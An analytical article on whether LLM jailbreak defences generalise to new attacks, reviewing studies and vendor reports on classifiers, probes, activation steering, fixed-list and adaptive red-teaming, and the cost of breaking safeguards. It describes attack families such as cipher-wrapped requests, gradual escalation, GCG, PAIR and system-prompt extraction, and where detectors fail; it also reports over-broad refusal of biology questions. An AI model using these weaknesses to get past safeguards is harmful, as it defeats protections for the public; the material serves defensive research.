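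In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which legitimate security testers also do. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, fall in between. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the safety margin.

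The biology safeguards were even broader. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The system sent blocked queries to a less capable model, so users could still get an answer, but perhaps a worse one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

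FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for Fable 5, possibly because it ran its tests while this broad biology classifier was still in use. A product that blocks almost every biology question should also block most harmful ones, however they are disguised.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to that model, so the change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions.

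### What does "over 99%" cover?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report led to a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response and says it blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers one technique. It doesn't measure how often the classifier stops a different technique used to request the same help, or the same technique after an attacker has revised it to evade the classifier. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts it made or how much they varied. If most were close copies of the original prompts, a high block rate would be unsurprising.

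The figure is also weak evidence of protection against serious misuse. Anthropic considers the reported behaviour routine defensive work and says that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, but this comparison is a good reason to think that the technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and that blocking it therefore removed little danger.

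Anthropic also acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often, so readers can't weigh the improvement against the additional false alarms.

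## Does learning known attacks protect against new ones?

Anthropic trained its new classifier to block one known technique, but developers also want a defence trained on some attacks to work against others. How often it does depends on how much the other attacks differ from the ones it was trained on. Researchers use the word "new" for several degrees of difference, and a good result at one degree is weak evidence about the rest.

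### What counts as a new attack?

Suppose the bakery trains its chatbot to refuse when a customer asks for the lemon cake recipe in a short story. It could then test the chatbot on:

- a fresh instance, such as another short story with different characters;
- a variant, such as a radio play;
- a held-out pattern, such as a request in cipher, which the bakery deliberately kept out of the training;
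- a later attack, meaning whatever customers try next month.

Testing on fresh instances and variants of known attacks measures how well a defence generalises within a family, while testing on held-out patterns measures how well it generalises across families. Testing on later attacks comes closest to what the bakery wants to know, but the result is harder to interpret because next month's customers may invent something new or copy this month's story. Some researchers also hold out a whole dataset that someone else collected and formatted, though its prompts may use familiar patterns.

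Whether an attack counts as a variant or a held-out pattern depends on how the tester sorts attacks. PAIR and TAP, for example, are automated attacks that both use one language model to refine prompts against another. A tester who treats them as separate families, trains a defence on PAIR and tests it on TAP will report cross-family generalisation, although TAP is arguably only a variant of PAIR.

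### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the view that no defence yet resists every jailbreak, so developers should watch for successful ones and train against them quickly. They tested this approach on six attack strategies, such as disguising a request in a cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. They gave each defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests, and the researchers used these to update the defence.

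The best of the five defences the researchers compared was an input classifier further trained on the imitations. Averaged over three models, it cut the success rate of fresh attacks more than 240-fold and that of variants more than 15-fold. They set its threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests close to their earlier level, so the reduction did not come just from refusing more. However, the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection, which may have helped the classifier.

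Every variant that Peng and colleagues tested modified one of the six strategies, although they call the variants "out-of-distribution", which could suggest attacks of an unfamiliar kind. In the cipher case, the classifier was trained on requests in a Caesar cipher or in numerical character codes, then tested on requests in Morse code. The researchers did not test any strategy outside those six, so their figures measure only generalisation within a family of attacks.

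Even so, the variants kept much more of their strength than the fresh instances. Success rates fell by an average of 99.6% for fresh instances and 93.6% for variants, so the share of the original success rate that remained was about 16 times as large for variants. A variant that had worked half the time would still work about 3% of the time, and an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once.

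A filter that matches each prompt against text patterns also cut the success of fresh attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on variants than the classifier did.

Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can find harmful answers after users have received them. That delay may be acceptable for spam, but much less so for weapons, where one complete answer could be enough to cause harm.

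### Attacks left out of training

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a defence handles attack patterns it has not learned. They used an existing defence called AlphaSteer. It adjusts a model's activations while the model reads a prompt, pushing the model to refuse if the prompt looks like a jailbreak. They trained AlphaSteer on one attack family, then two, three and finally six, and tested it each time on all six.

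The table shows results for one small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how harmful and useful the model's answers were, so lower is safer. Bold marks the families in the training data.

| Training data | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
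| GCG, AutoDAN | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8** | **7.2** | **6.8** |

Training on GCG alone partly protected against other attack families. It nearly halved the average score of the five other attacks, from 59.0 to 32.3, perhaps because the defence learned something about harmful requests in general. But adding more families to the training set gave little further protection against families still left out. The average score for PAIR, TAP and FewShot fell only from 32.8 to 29.6 as the training set grew from one family to three, then dropped to 7.2 once the set included them.

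A developer using this defence would get most of the general benefit from the first entry in the catalogue. Each later entry would mainly protect against the attack it describes. It is unclear how far this applies to other defences, since Chen and colleagues tested one defence on one model and were proposing a replacement, which gave them an interest in the existing defence failing.

Results from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, support the same conclusion. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict whether each attempt would succeed. Half the attempts had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the training and test data covered the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of five models and at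 least 70% on the other two.

The researchers then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing attack was typically below 70%. Individual results often fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing and means the probe had learned a signal that points the wrong way for the new attack. Accuracy stayed higher only for a Mistral model without safety training. The probes predicted whether an attack would succeed rather than whether a prompt was an attack, so their error rates don't carry over directly to input classifiers.

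Detectors sometimes do well against types of attack left out of their training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. In tests that left each of four attack families out of training in turn, it caught 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family and raised no false alarms. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

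This task is much narrower than detecting jailbreaks in general. Attacks in all four families are meant to extract the same thing, so a detector can learn that shared aim and ignore much of the wrapping. An output classifier that recognises recipes has a similar advantage. General jailbreak detectors must handle many aims as well as many wrappings, so they are probably more likely to rely on the wrappings they were trained on.

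### When learning one attack weakens protection against others

Adding an attack to a defence can also make the defence weaker against other attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond AUROC* with several detectors. One was MTK, described in the second section, which compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and plainly malicious reference prompts.

The researchers set the threshold so that MTK would flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, and tested it on twelve attack families. On Llama-3, it caught 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts but only 0.2% of SAA prompts, which add a string of text to the request. The researchers then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and reset the threshold to meet the same 5% target. The table shows average detection rates before and after this change.

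| Model | SAA before | SAA after | Eleven other families before | Eleven other families after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

The change fixed the failure to detect SAA on Llama-3 and Vicuna, but modestly reduced detection of other attacks. On Mistral, it made detection of SAA slightly worse and nearly eliminated detection of all other attacks.

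As a control, the researchers also swapped in ordinary malicious prompts. On Llama-2, this lowered detection of the other families just as much, so SAA probably didn't cause the loss. But the control barely changed the results for Llama-3 and Vicuna, and on Mistral, detection of the other families fell only to 41.7%.

These losses can happen because changing the reference set changes the scores of all prompts, including harmless ones. The threshold then has to move to keep false positives at 5%, and attacks that scored just above it may end up below. A developer who retested only SAA on Llama-3 would see detection rise from almost nothing to 100% and miss these losses. The 100% was also fairly easy to reach, because the SAA prompts in the test all carried the same harmful request and differed mainly in the added string.

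The detectors also had trouble with unfamiliar harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on a curated set of instructions, aiming for 5% false positives, but MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. On Llama-2, much of the apparent protection depended on blocking too many of these prompts, since average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0% when they reset the threshold using real traffic.

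Even a 5% false-positive rate is too high for a large public service. At a target rate of 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. All the attacks were public, and nobody had adapted them to the detectors.

### Familiar attacks from an unfamiliar source

A classifier may also fail on attacks much like those it has learned, just because they come from a different dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin compared the usual test, in which the developer trains on part of each dataset and tests on the rest, with one that holds out a whole dataset at a time for testing.

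His main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. This means the probe ranked the wrong prompt higher in 8.8% of pairs instead of 0.4%. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

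One likely reason is that probes can learn to recognise datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, of which six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. A probe that recognised the format of one of these 11 datasets could label its prompts correctly from the format alone. For example, it could learn to label messages resembling the Enron company's e-mails as harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

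But he does not claim these shortcuts explain the whole gap. Removing the 14 most suspicious features changed the AUC by only about 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much of the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and published the study at a workshop, but he has released the code, so others can check the result. The held-out dataset may contain patterns that also appear in the others, so the result doesn't measure cross-family generalisation. This makes the drop more worrying for developers who rely on public datasets, because some of it may come from attacks their classifier should already know.

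It also casts some doubt on tests that leave out an attack family but keep everything else the same. In the study of system prompt leakage, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. The detector may have learned partly to recognise that pool, and if so, the 99.98% figure overstates how well it would do on real traffic.

### Attacks that appeared later

Training a detector on earlier traffic and testing it on later traffic comes closer to the problem developers face. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the remaining months without updating it. When allowed to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks overall and 5.5% in the final month.

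They then retrained the detector each week on its own judgements. The detector labelled the new prompts as harmless or malicious, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. This reduced the miss rate to 0.3%, the same as retraining with correct labels for every prompt. It worked because the attacks changed slowly. The detector could still recognise most of one week's slightly altered jailbreaks, and learning from them helped it recognise the next week's.

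A detector that retrains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes if it starts with too little human-labelled data. When the researchers gave the detector only one week of human-labelled data and allowed 1% false positives, weekly retraining on its own labels raised the miss rate from 2.0% to 2.5%. With retraining every two months, the miss rate was 3.7%. With correct labels, it would have been 0.2% or 0.3%.

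The dataset also makes the problem look easier than it probably was. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for prompts that worked, and the researchers used the votes to simulate which prompts people would have chosen each day. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from just 76 prompts, combined with different harmful requests. A prompt that stayed popular could appear in both the training month and many later ones, so a jailbreak from a later month was often a new instance of a known attack.

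Piet and colleagues also tested the self-updating detector on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Among prompts that obtained a harmful answer, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks, whereas it had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the dataset. Weekly updates would probably not help much, because the detector would label most of a new attack as harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

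The researchers therefore built a second system that detects jailbreaks by their effects. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the user's request from the text around it, replaces the request with each of ten other harmful requests, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the small model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak. It caught 79% of the successful GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks, but did worse than the self-updating detector on the ordinary jailbreaks.

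The two systems could work together. The second acts after the model has answered, so it can't stop an attack from succeeding the first time, but it could find new attacks for analysts to add to the detector's training data. This would provide the early warning that rapid response depends on. The second system would still miss a jailbreak that works for only one request, because the jailbreak would stop working when the request was replaced.

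### Are new attacks made from old parts?

If new attacks mostly recombine old techniques, a good catalogue already contains the parts of future jailbreaks, and defenders could train on combinations before attackers find them. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) argue for this recombination hypothesis in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*. They extracted 16,901 "skills" from 32 papers dated November 2022 to November 2024. A skill is a description of what a jailbreak prompt does, such as presenting the request as academic research.

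Researchers used attacks from before 15 August 2024 to build a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, then tested how well it could describe the skills in later attacks. Describing a later skill took five to seven dictionary entries on average. As the researchers added more attacks to the dictionary, it explained unseen attacks better, but the improvement levelled off. They take this as evidence that attackers are producing fewer really new techniques.

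This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a large vocabulary can describe almost anything. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five of the dictionary's 397 entries, and nearly 300 trillion ways to choose seven. Even if some combination of entries describes a new attack, that doesn't mean anyone could have used the dictionary to predict it. The levelling-off could mean that attackers have few new ideas left, or only that the dictionary has become broad enough to describe whatever they do.

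A skill is also hard to call familiar if describing it takes five to seven old ones. If attackers were reusing their techniques unchanged, one entry should usually be enough. Researchers could test the method by using the same dictionary to describe something other than jailbreaks, such as advertising methods. If those descriptions fitted almost as well, the good fit for later jailbreaks would be little evidence that they reuse old skills.

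The test also covered only about three and a half months of "later" attacks, from the cutoff to November 2024, when the papers end. The 18% novelty rate in the survey by Iyer and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show how many of the new attacks recombine old ones.

A defence based on the hypothesis is more convincing evidence, because it has to work before anyone explains the new attack. Dabas and colleagues trained two small open-weight models to resist prompts that combined skills from the dictionary. They report that the training made answers to unseen attacks less harmful without causing excessive refusals, and that one of the models did better than OpenAI's o4-mini against most attack families. Covering more skills improved the results, and training on combinations of several skills also helped against more complex attacks.

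So combinations seem to be good training material. This might be because most new attacks are recombinations, or because any sufficiently varied set of harmful prompts helps a model generalise. Training another model on equally varied prompts from outside the dictionary would help separate these explanations.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a developer still has to choose which combinations to train on. FAR.AI's 67 building blocks produced over 100 million variants, and a dictionary of 397 skills allows far more. The defence would have to generalise from a tiny sample of them. Results from Kirch and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult, because attacks that look similar to a person may affect different features of a model. For example, two prompts that both claim to be for academic research could need different defences.

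### Training on simulated attacks

Chen and colleagues tried to train a defence without any examples of jailbreaks. They noticed that certain changes to a model's activations could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, much as a real jailbreak does. Their method searches for many such changes, focuses on the ones the current defence handles worst, and trains the defence to correct them. It then repeats the search against the improved defence.

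The defence learns a function *f* that gives high values to activations typical of refusals. When the model reads a prompt, the defence moves the activations *h* a few small steps in the direction that increases *f* fastest:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + η∇*f*(*h*ₖ)

Here η sets the size of each step. Training keeps the slope of *f* close to zero around harmless activations and makes it steep around the simulated jailbreaks, so the steps should hardly change the activations of ordinary requests. The correction can therefore vary between prompts, whereas simpler steering methods shift the activations for every prompt in the same direction.

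The table compares this method with AlphaSteer, the defence that relied on examples. The attack score is the average over the same six families as before. The false-positive rate is for harmless questions that a benchmark's designers wrote to look suspicious, so it would be much lower for ordinary traffic.

| Model | Attack score: no defence | AlphaSteer | Simulated attacks | False positives: no defence | AlphaSteer | Simulated attacks |
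|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.4% | 24.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 1.7% | 25.6% | 20.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6% | 25.5% | 23.3% |

For Mistral, a defence that had seen no jailbreaks did slightly better than AlphaSteer did after training on all six families. This is the best result here for protection against held-out patterns, since all six families were new to the first defence. Chen and colleagues describe attack success as "mostly below 5%", which is a little generous, because only 10 of the 18 scores were below 5%.

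With the defence, false positive rates were between two and twelve times as high as without it. The increase may be even larger on other borderline questions, because the defence had trained on examples from the same benchmark. The six attacks are old and well known. When the researchers optimised GCG against the defence, its score on Mistral rose from 7.1 to 15.5.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence about why the method works. As training went on, the simulated activations came to resemble those from all six families of real jailbreaks more closely, and the attack scores fell. When they simulated only activations that made the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, the resemblance stopped increasing earlier and the defence was weaker. They compared only the 20 simulated activations closest to each family, so the results don't show that a typical simulation was realistic. They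 also caution that this evidence doesn't prove causation.

### Why does protection fail to carry over?

One explanation, which Wei and colleagues argued for in 2023, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than a model learns to handle in its general training. This is the idea behind mismatched generalisation, described in the first section. If it is right, the remedy is more varied safety training, which developers have to keep extending as models learn to do more.

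Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) suggest in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how a model represents its input, that is, in the activations it computes from a prompt. If two models represent text in similar ways, they should have similar flaws, and a jailbreak that works on one should tend to work on the other.

To test this, they ran 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open-weight models, collecting ten answers to each prompt. They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each model, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of every prompt, which are the prompts with the most similar activations. If *G* and *G*′ are the two models' lists of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is the share of all listed pairs that appear in both:

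similarity = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. This relationship was never weak for highly similar models, and the trend was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Similar models often come from the same developer, which may have used much the same data for their general and safety training. That would give them similar representations and also the same gaps in their refusal training. Measuring similarity on harmless prompts keeps refusals out of the measure but doesn't remove the effect of shared training data. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so transfer doesn't require similar representations.

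The other studies don't clearly favour either explanation. The probes' failures in Kirch and colleagues' experiments make it unlikely that all jailbreaks exploit a single flaw, though they could exploit many separate ones. The success of the defence that uses simulated attacks suggests that wider coverage helps, as the first explanation predicts. But that defence also works by changing the model's representations, so its success is compatible with the second explanation too.

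Fomin's experiments offer a more direct comparison, although he designed them for another purpose. He trained probes on different language models using the same datasets, and left InjecAgent, a collection of hidden instructions for AI agents, out of the training data. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Both probes learned from the same examples, so gaps in those examples can't explain the difference. It may come from the models' representations, or partly from the fixed threshold, since a probe can rank attacks fairly well and still score them all just below the cut-off.

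If the representations do matter, a developer could gain more by combining detectors built on different models than by adding more examples to one detector. One detector might then catch an attack that another misses. Cunningham and colleagues' combination of a probe and a separate classifier worked well for much the same reason.

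## What does a good score on a fixed list show?

Combining detectors may close some gaps, but the developer still has to find out how many remain. Most developers start by testing against a fixed list of attacks. The result is easy to misread because reports often give the average success rate across the list, while an attacker can use whichever attack works best.

Suppose the bakery tries ten attacks on its chatbot. Nine never get the lemon cake recipe, and the tenth gets it 60% of the time. The average success rate is 6%, but a customer who knows the tenth attack has an 84% chance of getting the recipe within two tries.

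### The best attack on the list

Let *s*(*a*) be the success rate of an attack *a* against a particular system. The system's vulnerability is the highest value of *s*(*a*) over *A*, the set of all possible attacks. A fixed-list test can find only the highest value over *L*, the attacks on the list. Since *L* is part of *A*,

max *s*(*a*) over *L* ≤ max *s*(*a*) over *A*

The list therefore gives a lower bound on the chatbot's vulnerability. If one attack gets the recipe 60% of the time, the vulnerability is at least 60%, and no other test can reduce that figure unless the bakery changes the chatbot. If all ten attacks fail, the lower bound is zero, as it was before the test.

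A clean result on a fixed list has some practical value. Many people who want forbidden help will copy a known jailbreak, and a system that resists the known ones should stop them. But the test doesn't show what a more inventive attacker could do.

Even a failure proves weakness only if the measured success rate is reliable. When a tester tries many attacks a few times each, some will do well by luck. If 1,000 attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and the tester tries each on eight requests, about 56 will succeed at least four times. The tester has to retry the attacks that seemed to work on new requests, as Timm and colleagues did, and check that the judge isn't counting failed attacks as successes.

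Researchers learned the same lesson earlier with image classifiers, which attackers can fool by making tiny changes to a picture. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They designed attacks for those defences and got past six completely and a seventh partly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Carlini and others adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences failed in over 90% of attempts, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

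### When developers know the list

A second problem is that developers who know which attacks are on the list can train on them until the success rate over *L* falls to zero, while the success rate over *A* barely changes. The score then overstates the protection.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resistance to known prompt injections, where 1 is perfect. One set of attacks targets connectors, which link a model to outside services. Another targets web search and calls to software functions. OpenAI describes this second set as stronger versions of the attacks in largely the same format.

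| Model | Known attacks on connectors | Stronger attacks on search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on the known attacks but scored below 0.7 on the stronger ones. The two sets involve different tasks, so the strength of the attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who saw only the first column would have thought the problem nearly solved. Scores on the known attacks also can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5, because both scored the maximum.

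OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the models on these attacks. Scores in the second column rose too, which suggests some real improvement, unless the developers had also learned that set. OpenAI has since complemented both sets by testing the models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent new attacks.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of about 80 years of computation on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. It tested the best jailbreak on tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with all the safeguards on. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Like Anthropic's figure of over 99%, the 0% covers only the attack that the developer had just defended against.

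### The same scenarios with more attempts

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much a test misses when the attacker can't react to the target. They wrote 21 scenarios, each with a job for the model, some input the attacker controls, and a rule that a program can check. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept. The attacker writes an author's rebuttal and wins if the model accepts a paper whose scores are too low. In another, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password.

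Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for a total of 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers then worked out what the attack success rate would have been if they had stopped the same battles sooner.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
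|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who allowed only one round would have seen no failures by Opus or GPT-5.4 in 315 battles each. Failure rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computation. Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

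The first round differs slightly from a fixed-list test because the attacker wrote each opening attempt specifically for the experiment. A list of attacks that had already worked elsewhere might have done better.

Extra attempts also help an attacker who learns nothing from them, so the table alone doesn't show that adapting mattered. Jain and colleagues tested this on three of the scenarios by giving two groups of attackers the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while the others won none. The experiment was small, and Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, but it is strong evidence that feedback helped.

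The defender's lack of memory also helped the attackers. In another experiment, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defender could remember earlier rounds, and to 14.8% when the attacker also had instructions written for that situation. The 57.4% figure is relevant to attackers who open a new chat for each attempt. Anybody can do this, although a developer that monitors whole accounts might notice.

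The researchers also turned their adaptive attacks into something like a fixed list by saving the messages from 62 successful battles. They sent each sequence three times to each of the three models. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% of those against the other two. A developer can therefore use saved attacks to check its own repairs, but attacks found on one company's model may be a poor test of another's.

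### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol appears to show the same gap in a commercial product. It resisted every attack on FAR.AI's list in July 2026, yet the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing. According to OpenAI, AISI often developed them within hours. Some worked for long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, but its summary doesn't give the number of rounds or AISI's threshold for "universal".

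The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Week of 13 July, after launch | Before launch |
| Safeguards | Those of the public product | Changed by OpenAI between rounds |
| Access | Ordinary paid interface | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier verdicts |
| Attacks | 1,500 chosen in advance | Developed during the testing |
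| Task | Answers to single requests in five domains | Cyber misuse, including long tasks by an AI agent |

AISI's access probably saved it a lot of time compared with an equally skilled outsider, who can see that the system has blocked a message but not which safeguard blocked it or why. However, outsiders have months to try, and there are many more of them.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, so FAR.AI probably tested a stronger system than AISI did. AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

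The two results are compatible, since the public product resisted attacks that nobody had designed for it, while earlier versions failed against skilled people who could study them. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from adapting the attacks rather than from the access or the repairs. *Adaptive Adversaries* is better evidence on that point, because its history experiment changed only what the attacker could see.

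The results for GPT-5.5 are similar. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. The Decoder reports that AISI had earlier developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, and a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so these two results also concern different systems.

Results from two fixed lists can also differ. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. FAR.AI's test showed no sign of this weakness. The candidate may have lacked some of the public product's filters, or SecureBio's prompts may have been closer to ordinary science. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August, so these results may not apply to the newer version.

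### The case for fixed lists

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the target. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 5.4% against the same three defenders. A developer that chose GPT-5.4 rather than Opus as its attacker would have made its product look about three times as safe. Jain and colleagues point out that attacker models sometimes refuse to write attacks, which may partly explain the difference. They also ran a competition in which teams built attackers and defenders around the same small open-weight model. The best attacker's success rate was still 23.3 percentage points higher than the worst's.

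An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound, though usually a higher and more useful one. If two developers hire different red teams and report different success rates, readers can't tell whether the gap comes from the products or the teams.

A fixed list removes this difficulty, because every model faces the same attacks and anyone with the list can repeat the test. It also takes much less work to run. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of their standard because each one needs its own search against the live model, which was feasible for a few prompts but not for thousands of variants.

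Fixed lists take few resources to run, which is valuable because an attacker refused by one model can try another. The public's safety therefore depends heavily on the most weakly defended capable model that people can reach. Fixed lists are good at finding that model because a failure proves that a model is vulnerable, even though a pass doesn't prove that it is safe.

Comparisons based on a fixed list can still misstate how much models differ. Jain and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten other models, and these worked in 2.7% of trials against Opus, 7.3% against GPT-5.4 and 40.3% against Gemini. The models ranked in the same order in the live battles, but there Gemini looked about twice as vulnerable as Opus, compared with 15 times in the replays. Each model faced a somewhat different set of saved attacks, which may explain some of the exaggeration.

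*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require FAR.AI's standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models to examine more closely. The second use seems safer. If passing the test were a condition of government contracts, developers would have a strong incentive to train their models on the list, and the test would soon become less useful.

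### Reporting what a break costs

A pass-or-fail result also leaves out large differences in how hard models are to break. A model that an amateur can jailbreak in ten minutes and one that takes an expert team a week would both fail an adaptive test. A tester can record the difference by reporting the money, time or number of attempts the break took.

FAR.AI's dollar figures depend on roughly three quantities:

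cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one works

An attacker who pays two cents per attempt and tries each variant eight times will spend about $8 to find a jailbreak if one variant in 50 works. Stronger safeguards raise this cost mainly by making working variants rarer.

Timm and colleagues also increase the estimate when the successful variants resemble one another, because ten versions of one trick are a single weakness. This adjustment doesn't fit the attacker they describe, who tries variants in random order. If ten of 1,000 variants work, that attacker will need about 91 tries on average to find one, whether or not the ten are alike. The resemblance matters more afterwards, because the developer may be able to block all ten with one repair.

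The exact figures depend on how the attacker searches. When Timm and colleagues varied the number of trial requests per variant, the typical cost ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost was lower for Grok at every setting.

Time is a more natural unit for human testers, and AISI already uses it. The time depends on the testers' skill and access, so a report also has to state who did the testing and what they could see.

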